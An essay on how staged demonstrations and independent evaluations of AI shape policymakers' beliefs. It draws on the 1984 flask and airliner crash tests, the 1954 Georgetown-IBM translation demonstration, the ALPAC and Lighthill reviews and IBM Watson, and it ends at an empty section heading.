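# How AI demonstrations and evaluations shape what policymakers believe AI can do

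## What a demonstration can prove and what an evaluation can prove

Governments fund artificial intelligence (AI), buy it, regulate it and defend against it, and these decisions depend on what they believe AI systems can do. Few ministers, legislators or generals can test a system themselves, so they rely on demonstrations and evaluations by others. In a demonstration, a company or laboratory shows a system at work, for example in a match against a human champion, at a product launch or in a live briefing. In an evaluation, testers set a system many tasks, count its failures as well as its successes, and write up the result. Some testers work for governments, including those at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both examine advanced models. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal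 measurement agency. These institutes are recent, but demonstrations have a longer history. In 1954, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated text.

In a staged demonstration, the presenter chooses the task, the conditions and the timing. In an evaluation, the tester fixes the tasks, conditions and scoring in advance and includes the failures in the report. Even when both are honest, they can support very different conclusions.

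### Who controls the test, and who sees it

In a journal issue on technology demos (Eckel, Ernst and Schröter 2023, in *Tech*), the sociologist Claude Rosental describes a one-day investment summit in Jerusalem in 2020, which had more than 23,000 registered participants and a session called "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow". One company presented a device that turns a Wi-Fi box into a radar, and its demo showed how the device could detect an old man's fall at home and automatically call his family and the emergency services. A health ministry thinking of buying the device would want to know how many falls it misses and how often it calls an ambulance when no one has fallen, but one staged fall isn't enough to measure either rate.

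Who controls a demonstration or evaluation can vary independently of who gets to see it, so holding one in public does not by itself make it trustworthy.

| Form | Who controls it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Televised match | The presenter picks the game, opponent and date, but not the opponent's moves | Anyone |
| Launch video | The presenter, who also picks which take to publish | Anyone, though only the edited result |
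| Closed-door demonstration | The presenter | Selected officials, with no public record of the full session |
| Leaderboard (a public ranking of models by test score or users' votes) | The organiser or the voters set the tasks; developers can choose which model to enter | Anyone, though often only the scores |
| Government test | The agency, within the access the developer grants | The agency and those it briefs, and the public if it publishes |

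A match is hard to classify as either a demonstration or an evaluation. Eckel and Ernst, in their introduction to the issue, call the 2016 contest between the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol "an AI-demonstration wrapped as a competition". That seems right about its purpose, but developers have less control over a match than over a launch video. Lee chose his own moves, and the program could have lost in public.

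When a demonstration has a large audience, more people can spot a trick and the presenter has more to lose by failing, but the audience cannot add tasks that the presenter left out. An official who types in her own question at a closed-door session takes some control of the test, even though nobody else is watching. A third-party evaluation, run by someone other than the developer, takes the most control away from the developer, even if the report stays confidential. If it does, though, outsiders have to take the agency's word for what it found.

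### Two crashes in 1984

In 1988, the sociologist of science Harry Collins used two crashes, neither involving AI, to distinguish experiments from displays of virtuosity. An experiment, in his sense, is an attempt to find something out, and its result is open. A display of virtuosity shows a skill the performers already have, and they are fairly sure beforehand how it will end, though from a distance it can look the same as an experiment.

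Other fields draw similar distinctions. Physicists know the result of a demonstration experiment in advance, as Europhysics News (2023) explains. If the apparatus does something else, they conclude that they ran the experiment wrongly and repeat it until it comes out right. In software engineering, *‘Good’ Organisational Reasons for ‘Bad’ Software Testing* distinguishes "trying" a technology, which means pushing it to its various limits, from "showing" it, which means having it pass particular tests for a particular audience.

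Collins's first case was a train crash staged by Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy steel containers called flasks. The public disliked this practice. On 17 July 1984, the board drove a train into one of the flasks at 100 miles per hour in front of television cameras. Immediately afterwards, its chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said that if people did not accept this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the remark in *Crash!* from the board's own film of the event.

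The engineers had good reason to expect success. According to *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007), the crash came near the end of a four-year programme costing some £4 million. The board's teams had dropped scale models of the flask, built computer models of the impact and, in March 1984, dropped a full-size flask nine metres to meet the international regulations. They invited more than 300 reporters and photographers to the crash and had to get everything right first time. The train threw the flask about 55 metres, broadly as predicted. Pressure inside the flask fell from 0.69 to 0.688 megapascals, close to the smallest change the gauge could register.

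The crash put a peak force of 29 meganewtons on the flask, about 40% of the 75 meganewtons measured in the nine-metre drop test. Hundreds of millions of people saw the crash on television, far more than remember the drop test.

The crash still produced a real and reassuring finding, because the comparison of forces suggested that the regulatory test was harsher than a very bad rail accident. But viewers saw only one design of flask survive one kind of impact. The regulations also covered fire and immersion, and the board's study of its routes listed other accidents, including a flask falling more than 20 metres on to rock, which the board estimated had a probability of about one in 100 million per year. The case for the flasks' safety rested on the whole programme, not just on the film that Marshall offered the public.

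The second crash was a US test of whether a fuel additive called FM-9 would suppress fire when an airliner crash-landed. The additive had worked in simulated impacts. On 1 December 1984 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US air safety, flew an obsolete Boeing 720 by remote control into a dry lakebed in California. According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), the aircraft was supposed to touch down wheels-up with its wings level, so that eight steel posts would slice open the fuel tanks and leave the fuselage whole. Instead the left wing dropped and struck the ground early. The aircraft swung round, a post tore into an engine on the right wing, and leaking fuel caught fire at once. Crews needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

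NASA's fact sheet concludes that the modified fuel was ineffective in limiting the fire, and records that the FAA dropped its plan to require it. But a much earlier NASA document, Hayduk's (1986) summary in *Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration*, describes the crash as much more severe than planned and generally considered unrepresentative of the survivable accidents in which the fuel could help. The impact had exposed large amounts of fuel already processed for the engines, along with hydraulic fluid and unexpectedly hot ignition sources.

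If the crash was an experiment, the fire counts against FM-9. But if the engineers were displaying something they had already established on a smaller scale, the fire means that they flew the approach badly and should try again, as a physics lecturer would after a classroom demonstration went wrong. They had one aircraft rigged for the crash, and nobody tried again. A single run under the wrong conditions cannot settle which reading is right. Hayduk's seems the better account of what the fire shows about the additive in the planned scenario, though a regulator could fairly answer that real crashes do not follow a plan either.

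### Performance and competence

The flask and the fuel raise the problem of extending a result to other accidents. People often extend an AI system's result much further, because they interpret its success as they would a person's. The roboticist Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, separates performance, which is doing a particular task, from competence, which is the wider ability that a human who did the task would have. A strong human chess player can explain why a type of move is good and teach it to a beginner. The chess programs of the time could do neither, though they could beat every human player. A program of 2014 could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it was no use for guiding a robot to the baby. A person who can label the photograph also knows where the baby is in it and how to hold a bottle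 for the baby.

When a person performs a task well, it is reasonable to infer that they are competent at related tasks, because human abilities tend to occur together. The same inference goes wrong with machines because their abilities are grouped differently. In a later essay, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks states as a law that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence in related areas, and that their estimate is usually far too high.

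Brooks's own estimates have held up poorly, including the later essay's claim that language models cannot reason at all. This does not refute the distinction, but it shows that people can underestimate a system as well as overestimate it. An official who knows that a system is bad at something any child can do may wrongly infer that it is also bad at things experts find hard. General capability, meaning ability that carries over to tasks and conditions other than those shown, should be tested directly, because an impressive success or embarrassing failure on one task reveals little about it.

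### What a benchmark score supports

Replacing a demonstration with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, helps with control, but people describing the score can still infer competence from performance alone. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, asks officials to check exactly what a developer is claiming, what the test measured, and whether the two match. On the brief's account, validity, the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score, depends on the claim as much as on the test, so the same score can be valid evidence for one claim and worthless for another.

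What an evaluation can prove depends on whether the claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstraction, such as intelligence, that a tester can only measure indirectly. High marks in a standardised maths test are decent evidence that a model will work as a calculator, but concluding that the model is intelligent requires much more evidence.

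The brief then sets out five ways in which a claim can outrun its evidence:

- Content validity: does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- Criterion validity: does it agree with a standard that others have already validated?
- Construct validity: does it measure the intended ability, or something else, such as skill at taking tests?
- External validity: do the results hold in other settings?
- Consequential validity: does the evaluation take account of what happens when people interpret and use the scores?

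Salaudeen and colleagues take GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, as an example and assess three claims that people might base on a high score. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of the questions correctly. The first claim, that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, mostly holds. The second, that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general, needs more evidence, because GPQA leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. They find the third, that it can reason at graduate level in general, largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to show, for instance, that GPQA scores track results in real graduate exams and on reasoning problems outside science.

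The authors label these grades as their own subjective judgement. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the grade means only that this score does not establish it. The brief offers less support for its assertion that the gap between tests and claims is "driving misguided policy decisions". Its one concrete legal example is Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which uses benchmark performance in classifying models by risk. The example shows that benchmarks have entered law, but it does not identify a decision that a misread benchmark made worse.

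### The arithmetic of a chosen task

How much should a success move an official's beliefs? Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the statement "this system is general". A presenter then shows it succeeding at a task of the presenter's choice. If the system really is general, success was 95% likely. If it is not general, success was still 90% likely, because the presenter would hardly have picked a task that the system fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

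(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

Her belief should rise from 10% to about 10.5%. If an outsider selects the tasks instead, a general system might pass 90% of the time and a narrow one only 10%. A pass would then raise her belief to 50%. The figures are invented, but the contrast between the two tests does not depend on their exact values.

| Test | Pass rate if general | Pass rate if not | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
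|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task the presenter chose | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Tasks an outsider drew | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, so a result that was likely either way carries little information. Difficulty by itself does not enter the formula, and a task can be extraordinarily hard for humans yet fail to separate a general system from a narrow one. Ten successes in a row on chosen tasks, even if each counted as fresh evidence, would raise the official's confidence that the system is general only to about 16%, whereas a second pass on newly drawn outside tasks would raise it from 50% to 90%. An official who mistakes the demonstration for the outside test ends up at 50% when she should be at 10.5%.

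A demonstration is even weaker evidence when viewers can't see the failed attempts. Suppose a narrow system performs a trick successfully half the time, and the company films five attempts and publishes the best. The chance of at least one success is 31 in 32, or about 97%, so viewers would probably see a success whether or not the system was reliable. This is the practical reason to insist that evaluations report the system's failures.

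All of this concerns generality, but a single success can be close to decisive on whether any machine can do a certain thing at all. If the thing were impossible, an honest success would have probability zero, so one honest success settles the matter, however sceptical the official was and whoever chose the task. Such a success is called an existence proof. It shows that a machine can do the thing at least once, but not how often or how widely.

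That argument depends on the demonstration being honest. Brooks notes that companies deploying AI sometimes hide the people who assist it, as with self-driving cars in San Francisco that remote staff helped every couple of minutes. Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the feat is possible. She expects a demonstration to succeed 95% of the time if it is possible, and allows a 2% chance that a presenter would fake a success if it is not. Seeing a success then raises her estimate to about 84%. That is still a huge increase, and inspecting the equipment would remove most of the remaining doubt.

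Whether a demonstration is enough evidence depends on the decision. A hospital buying a diagnostic system needs to know how often the system errs, which a single demonstration can't show. A security agency may reasonably act on one demonstration that an attack is possible, because an attacker who can try a thousand times needs only one success. Two departments can therefore reasonably give the same demonstration very different weight.

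### Did the demonstration change the policy?

It is harder to find out what officials actually concluded than what they should conclude, because beliefs leave only indirect evidence. Hundreds of millions of people saw the train hit the flask, for example, but that number doesn't show whether they changed their minds about nuclear transport.

Public statements are the quickest evidence of policymakers' beliefs to find, but the least reliable. Rosental observed that politicians at the Jerusalem summit used the demos to associate themselves with technological progress, which an official can do without learning anything. Budgets are stronger evidence because they commit money, though an announced total may include money that a government had already promised. Laws are easier to trace because they often leave a record of drafts, hearings and amendments. Threat assessments, which are official judgements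 of what an adversary or a technology could do and how likely that is, come closest to recording what policymakers believe, but many remain secret.

Timing is usually the first evidence that anyone offers, and alone it is weak. A ministry that announces an AI programme a week after a famous match had very probably been drafting it for months. The match and the programme may also share a cause, since the technical advance behind the match would have reached the ministry's advisers through papers and products as well. And there are now so many demonstrations that almost any AI policy will come shortly after one. A claim that a demonstration caused a policy is much stronger if it survives questions like these:

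1. Did the people who made the decision cite the demonstration, preferably in working papers and not only in speeches?
2. What were they planning beforehand? An earlier draft or budget line gives a baseline, and only the departure from it needs explaining.
3. Does the policy fit what the audience saw, or would any news about AI have served equally well?
4. Did comparable governments that paid the event little attention act differently?
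5. What else happened at around the same time that could have produced the same decision?

The evidence that the aircraft crash changed policy is fairly good. Before December 1984 the FAA was trying to make airlines use the additive, and afterwards it cancelled the requirement. NASA, the FAA's partner in the test, writes that the crash marked the end of the attempt. But NASA's fact sheet dates from 25 years after the event, and it also describes a drawback of FM-9 unrelated to the fireball. The treated fuel could clog filters, so each engine needed a device to turn it back into something close to ordinary kerosene before burning it. If the FAA was already worried about fitting that device across the airlines' fleets, it might have welcomed a reason to stop. FAA papers from before the crash would help to show how much of the decision was due to the fire, if they weighed that burden.

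## The 1954 translation demonstration and the 1966 review that ended its funding

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over the following decade. In 1966, a committee the agencies had set up reported that no useful machine translation was in prospect. The committee also published the dates and amounts of the agencies' grants, which makes this demonstration's effect on policy easier to check than the burning airliner's effect on the fuel rule.

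### 250 words and six rules

Léon Dostert, who organised the demonstration, ran the language institute at Georgetown University in Washington and had set up simultaneous interpretation for the Nuremberg trials. He went to the first conference on machine translation, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 1952, as a sceptic and left as an enthusiast. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* gives the fullest account of what followed. Dostert thought a small working experiment would help the field more than further theory, and he and his friend Thomas Watson of IBM agreed to collaborate on one. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, wrote the translation rules. IBM's Peter Sheridan programmed them on the company's new 701 computer, which took up about as much floor space as a tennis court.

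They picked Russian because Washington knew too little about the Soviet Union. Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal", but a dozen or so longer ones dealt with politics, law, military affairs and other general topics. The dictionary held 250 words, stems and endings, only those that the selected sentences needed, with at most two English translations for each. Numerical codes on the entries determined which of six rules the computer applied:

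1. Swap two neighbouring words.
2. Choose between two translations by a code on what follows.
3. Look for a code on what comes before. If it is there, take the second translation (usually a blank). If not, take the first and move it in front.
4. Choose between two translations by a code on what comes before, and keep the order.
5. Choose by a code on the next word, for instance to decide whether to print "the".
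6. Copy out the first translation.

Before Sheridan wrote the program, people who knew no Russian tried the rules by hand with a set of cards. IBM described these testers as government officials and others in Washington, so a few officials had worked through the method before the public saw the machine.

The audience was made up of scientists, government specialists and reporters, according to a newspaper story reprinted in *The Georgetown-IBM Demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994). The demonstration began with sentences about chemistry and then moved to general ones. IBM counted more than sixty sentences in all, but reporters printed only twelve between them, and nearly every paper quoted the same three general sentences from IBM's press release, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech".

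That release, IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), called the computer an electronic "brain", and headline writers took up the phrase. But newspaper reports also mentioned that the system had only 250 words and six rules, and many repeated Dostert's description of the event as a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. Dostert also warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other.

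Dostert forecast that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. He guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd, who led IBM's side of the project, expected a purpose-built translating machine within three to five years, and Ubell (1954), in the New York Herald Tribune, reported that Dostert expected machines to read printed Russian in about the same time. The trade weekly Chemical and Engineering News went further, announcing above its story *Electronic Brain Translates Russian* (1954) that Russian scientific works were already being translated into English.

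### One sentence through the rules

One of the three favourites was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". Hutchins shows the codes that produced it. The team wrote the Russian words in its own Latin spelling and split some of them into a stem and an ending.

| Russian | Stored translations | What the computer did | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied it | Magnitude |
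| ugl- | coal / angle | Found code 222 on the next ending, so took the second | angle |
| -a | of / blank | Found no code 23 before it, so put "of" in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied it | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Found code 25 on the ending of the next word, so took the second | the relation |
| -yem | by / blank | Found no code 23, so put "by" in front | by the relation |
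| dlyin-, -i | length; of / blank | The same, with "of" | of length |
| dug-, -yi | arc; of / blank | The same, with "of" | of arc |
| k | to / for | Found code 221 on "radius", so took the first | to |
| radyius-, -u | radius; to / blank | Found code 23 on *k*, so dropped the second "to" | radius |

The computer did carry out these steps, and one of them rests on sound grammar. The Russian words for "angle" and "coal" take different endings in this position, so the ending reliably shows which is meant. Other steps worked only because Garvin knew which sentences were coming. The preposition *k* has many English translations, and he stored two. The program put "the" before "relation" because the next word happened to carry the code 25. For a new text, somebody would have to give each new noun codes that produced the right result beside every other word it might appear with.

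No such set of codes exists for ordinary text, as another word from the demonstration shows. The verb *yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things. Garvin gave "Vladimir" a code that selected "appears", for the sentence "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", and gave "law" and "understanding" a different code that selected "constitutes". But Russian also uses this verb in sentences like "Vladimir is the director", where the program would still have picked "appears". In a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, the code that selected "constitutes" was on "compounds", although the subject of the verb is "science", which Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery".

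The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Members of the Georgetown group later denied that they had staged a deception, and Hutchins largely accepts this for the chemistry sentences. With a bigger dictionary, the program could have translated more chemistry sentences that followed the same patterns. He does not accept it for the general sentences, which gave reporters the strongest impression of the program's range but depended on codes written for the occasion. When the Georgetown group got money for a full-scale project, it studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

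### Where the money came from

*Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), lists the grants in an appendix. By its count, the Department of Defense spent $11.9 million on machine translation research up to 1965, of which the Air Force provided $9.6 million. The National Science Foundation (NSF) spent $6.6 million and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) at least $1.3 million. Georgetown received about $1.7 million, less than a tenth of the total. Nearly all of Georgetown's money came from the CIA, some of it through the NSF. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, was a good friend of Dostert's.

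Hutchins describes the CIA's money as the immediate result of the demonstration, and he thinks that raising funds was probably Dostert's more important aim. The dates don't fit an immediate result well. ALPAC lists Georgetown's first grant, for $100,000, on 29 June 1956, almost two and a half years after the demonstration. An earlier version of his history, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins 2004), states that Georgetown had no official support until then, and that Soviet interest in machine translation seemed at the time to have prompted the grant. The earliest NSF grant on ALPAC's list went in October 1954 to MIT, which had appointed a researcher in 1951 to survey the prospects of machine translation and had held no demonstration.

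Officials were also willing to fund machine translation before the 1954 demonstration. At the 1952 conference, Duncan Harkin of the Department of Defense told the researchers that he believed his department, and probably other agencies, would fund projects. Officials wanted to follow Soviet science. Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), an article on a book by the historian Michael Gordin, cites a 1948 study which found that a third of all scientific papers in languages other than English were in Russian. Only 17 American high schools had taught Russian the year before. The government tried several remedies at once. In 1955 the NSF gave the American Institute of Physics a generous grant to have people, rather than computers, translate a leading Soviet physics journal.

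The demonstration may have influenced American funders partly through its effect on the Soviet Union. Dmitrij Panov, who directed the Soviet Institute of Scientific Information, visited IBM in early 1954 and apparently saw the system working. That October he surveyed the prospects for machine translation in the Soviet Union, and his survey led the KGB to support research at a Moscow computing institute. By 1956 the institute had a prototype that translated English into Russian with a vocabulary of about a thousand words. If Soviet interest did prompt the Georgetown grant, the Americans were responding in part to a programme that their own publicity had encouraged. Gordin's *The forgetting and rediscovery of soviet machine translation* describes the two countries as investing in explicit competition.

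The rivalry and demand for Soviet papers that Gordin emphasises explain why the funding existed better than the demonstration does. Hutchins is more convincing about expectations. He judges that the Defense Department, the armed services and the CIA all accepted optimistic predictions far too uncritically and spent more freely than they should have. He also credits the demonstration with stimulating new research groups in the United States and Europe, and those groups gave the agencies more proposals to fund. On this evidence, there would probably have been some American machine translation programme without Dostert's demonstration, but the demonstration made it easier to believe that it would succeed within five years.

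### What ALPAC measured

By 1963 the agencies had nothing like the system Dostert had forecast. That October the NSF's director, acting also for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form an advisory committee. The committee first met in April 1964, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chairman. Two members, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The others were the psychologist John Carroll, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and the linguists Eric Hamp and Charles Hockett. Hockett resigned before the committee began writing its report.

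The committee decided that the agencies could justify supporting such research either as science or as a way to meet a practical need. Most of the existing work had a practical aim, so the committee asked whether computers could translate better, faster or more cheaply than people.

Carroll compared six English versions of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by computers. He recruited 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read scientific Russian well. Each rated 144 sentences for intelligibility on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told which came from a machine or seeing two versions of the same sentence. They then compared each sentence with the original, or a careful translation of it, to judge how much meaning had been lost. The students' average intelligibility ratings were 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for the human versions, and 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73 for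 the machine versions. A score of 5 meant that a reader could work out the general idea after considerable study. Some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones, so a presenter free to choose the sentences could have made the computers look competitive.

The committee examined translation speed at the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where people corrected the computer's output. The average document took 109 days, mostly because of editing, production and queues. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that sent work out to part-time translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. It had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month, one of the committee's reasons for concluding that the country had no shortage of translation.

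For cost, the committee imagined an agency whose analysts needed 11 million words of Russian a year:

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the staff | Good | $440,000 |
| Computer output, corrected by people | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
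| Computer output, uncorrected | Unsatisfactory | over $80,000 |

The uncorrected output was so cheap that the committee had to explain why it was still a bad buy. A thousand Russian words cost $7.63 by computer and $21.60 from the Joint Publications Research Service, a saving of $13.97. But Carroll's readers took about twice as long over machine text, which the committee converted into an extra 0.08 hours per thousand words for an analyst costing $10 an hour. With N readers, the saving was therefore

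13.97 − 0.80 × N dollars per thousand words,

which falls to zero between 17 and 18 readers. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of most of its translations.

This is a good argument, but the break-even point depends heavily on reading speed. Another study the committee cited, by the American Institutes for Research, found that people were only 21% slower with uncorrected machine text than with human translation. With that figure, the break-even point is between 65 and 85 readers. At 175 readers, human translation still comes out ahead if everyone who receives a copy reads it. The formula also leaves out misunderstanding, and in the same study comprehension of physics texts was 29% lower with uncorrected machine output. ALPAC's conclusion therefore holds for widely circulated documents. The committee conceded that machine translation could have been the better choice for a paper that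 five specialists wanted quickly. But it thought there were too few such papers to justify running a computer centre.

### What it recommended, and how funding fell

ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It instead recommended supporting computer-aided research on language, to be judged as science and not by its practical results, and improvements to human translation, including the machine-made glossaries that West German military translators already used. In a separate statement, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on the research, more than the government had been spending on machine translation in an average year. The National Academy's reviewers had asked for the statement because they feared that agencies reading only the report would cut off funding for language computing altogether.

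Pierce wanted the new work done on a large scale because small experiments and miniature models of language had, he wrote, "proved seriously deceptive in the past". The report includes an example, the 1954 system. It prints samples from four recent systems, full of untranslated words and unresolved alternatives, then lists eleven sentences from the 1954 system and notes that these are easier to read.

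The decline in funding began before the committee met. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their funds for four or five years. Air Force spending, the largest item, fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. It then jumped to $2 million in 1964, the year the Ohio translation centre became fully operational, and dropped back to $680,000 in 1965. Hutchins (1996) notes that projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and that Georgetown received nothing after 1963. A few projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Even so, Hutchins holds ALPAC responsible for ending substantial US funding for some twenty years. The earlier cuts suggest that the report turned a decline already under way into settled policy and gave sponsors a respectable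 reason for it.

### Did ALPAC judge too narrowly?

Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project by then, told Nelson that the committee had never discussed its subject with his group and had paid too little attention to people who used machine translation. At the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly read uncorrected machine translations from Russian over the previous two years. An assistant director there said they were satisfied with the translations despite the poor grammar. The translations cost no less than human ones but arrived much sooner. This is evidence that some readers preferred a rough translation now to a good one later, a preference that Carroll's ratings could not have revealed. But the group was small, and its members had chosen to use the service.

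Hutchins's main complaint is that the committee considered only the needs of US agencies and scientists reading Russian, and ignored other languages and the needs of international business. The committee could fairly reply that three US agencies had asked it how to spend their own money. But in that case its findings applied only to those agencies, and many people outside government took them as a judgment of machine translation as a whole.

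He also objects to the comparison with 1954, because the later systems were general-purpose and worked on unprepared text, while the 1954 system was built for the sentences it translated. Two of the four later systems were still experimental prototypes. He is right about the comparison but a little unfair to the committee, which described the early sentences as "simple, or selected" and called them deceptive, and so was warning readers against the 1954 standard at least as much as applying it.

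The committee's treatment of editing is harder to defend. It had translators correct machine output and asked how the work compared with translating from scratch. Eight found it harder, eight found it easier and six saw no difference. In the main text of its report, the committee quoted at length a physicist who thought editing machine output was a waste of time, but it put the even split in an appendix. Hutchins also estimates that only about $12 million or $13 million of the famous $20 million went to US research on machine translation itself. The rest went to computer equipment, foreign grants and loosely related linguistics. He still thinks the committee was right to be sceptical, because the translations were poor and did not justify what the agencies had paid.

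### The Lighthill report

Britain also held a review a few years later, on a broader subject and with much less evidence. The Science Research Council, which funded research in British universities, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an independent opinion of artificial intelligence. His report, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, came out in 1973. He presented it as the view of a layman who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He did not test any systems or compare them with alternatives.

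Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of automation for practical purposes and of computer models of the brain. The third part, which centred on building robots and was supposed to connect the other two, had in his view failed to deliver what its researchers had promised. His main technical argument was what he called the combinatorial explosion. When a program solves a puzzle by searching through possible moves, the number of possibilities multiplies with each step, so a method that works on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. This problem resembles the trouble with Garvin's codes, and it was serious for the programs of the time. But Lighthill used an argument about one family of methods to support a judgement about a whole field.

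The council published the report together with replies from researchers. The BBC then televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London between Lighthill and the psychologist Richard Gregory, the American computer scientist John McCarthy, and Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory built robots. McCarthy objected that the three-part scheme had no place for the study of intelligence as a subject separate from automation and the brain. A televised debate gives viewers even less evidence than a demonstration does, because they can compare the speakers but not the systems. The council cut its support, and AI research in Britain shrank to a handful of universities.

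### Whether the reviews overshot

ALPAC's short-term judgement was better than its opponents'. In 1967 Macdonald predicted freely usable machine translation within four to five years, much as Dostert had in 1954, and both were wrong. The committee admitted that nobody could rule out a sudden advance, and it printed a letter in which Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, said he expected fully automatic translation to become practical some day.

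Readers of the ALPAC report drew broader conclusions than its evidence supported. Hutchins recalls that for years afterwards the public and most scientists believed machine translation was hopeless, and researchers kept quiet about their interest in it. ALPAC had measured only a few systems of the mid-1960s, translating Russian for a particular set of customers. People who concluded that computers would never translate well were generalizing from a narrow failure, as the public had done from a limited success in 1954. Computers now translate text for a vast number of people. Lighthill's report encouraged the same kind of overgeneralization more directly, because it judged a whole line of research without measurements that would have shown the limits of its evidence.

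Expecting too much of a technology is an easier mistake to discover than wrongly giving up on it. The agencies believed Dostert and paid for a decade of research, and the results eventually showed them that they had expected too much. An agency that wrongly gives up on a technology also stops paying for the work that would reveal the mistake. In this case, research that other governments continued to fund in Europe and Japan revealed it, and by Hutchins's account Washington took about two decades to begin catching up.

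## IBM Watson: from a television quiz to public hospitals

ALPAC compared machine and human translators twelve years after the 1954 translation demonstration. IBM's Watson, by contrast, had already been tested when it answered questions on American television in February 2011. NIST had for years tested question-answering systems at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), and IBM had entered an earlier system. Months before the broadcast, *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reported accuracy figures for both that system and Watson.

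### How Watson answered a clue

On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a host reads a clue and three contestants compete to buzz first. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to a contestant's winnings and a wrong one subtracts it, so contestants need to judge whether they know the answer, and they have about three seconds to do so. IBM wanted a challenge as popular as the 1997 chess match in which its computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but closer to its own business.

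Watson had no internet connection during play and worked from stored encyclopedias, news articles, literary works and similar text. Given the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", it first identified the kind of answer required, a man. It then searched its texts for several hundred candidate answers. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. For the rest, Watson had almost no chance of answering correctly. Quick checks cut the list to about 100.

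The computer then searched again with each candidate added to the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated what it found. One passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that counted matching words scored Ford and Nixon almost equally, but a program that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher because he received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, they ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817, but not Cervantes. Finally, a statistical model trained on old clues with known answers combined the scores, ranked the candidates and estimated the probability that the top one was right.

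Watson buzzed only if its estimated probability of being right was high enough for the state of the game. Good estimates mattered a great deal. A system that can answer 40% of clues correctly, and can tell perfectly which ones, can attempt half the clues and get 80% of its attempts right. If it can't tell at all, it will get 40% right however few it attempts. By 2010 Watson could attempt 70% of clues and get about 85% of those right, on test sets of more than 2,000 clues it had not seen before. Human winners typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85% to 95% of them right, although they had to beat two rivals to the buzzer, which Watson did not have to do in its test.

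The game suited this design. Most clues have a short factual answer that someone has already written down, and a contestant can usually stay silent without losing money. IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that the host has to explain. Accuracy that wins a quiz would look much worse in a hospital, where, at the 2010 rates, Watson would give no answer for 30 of every 100 patients and a wrong answer for about 10.

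### The match and the official test

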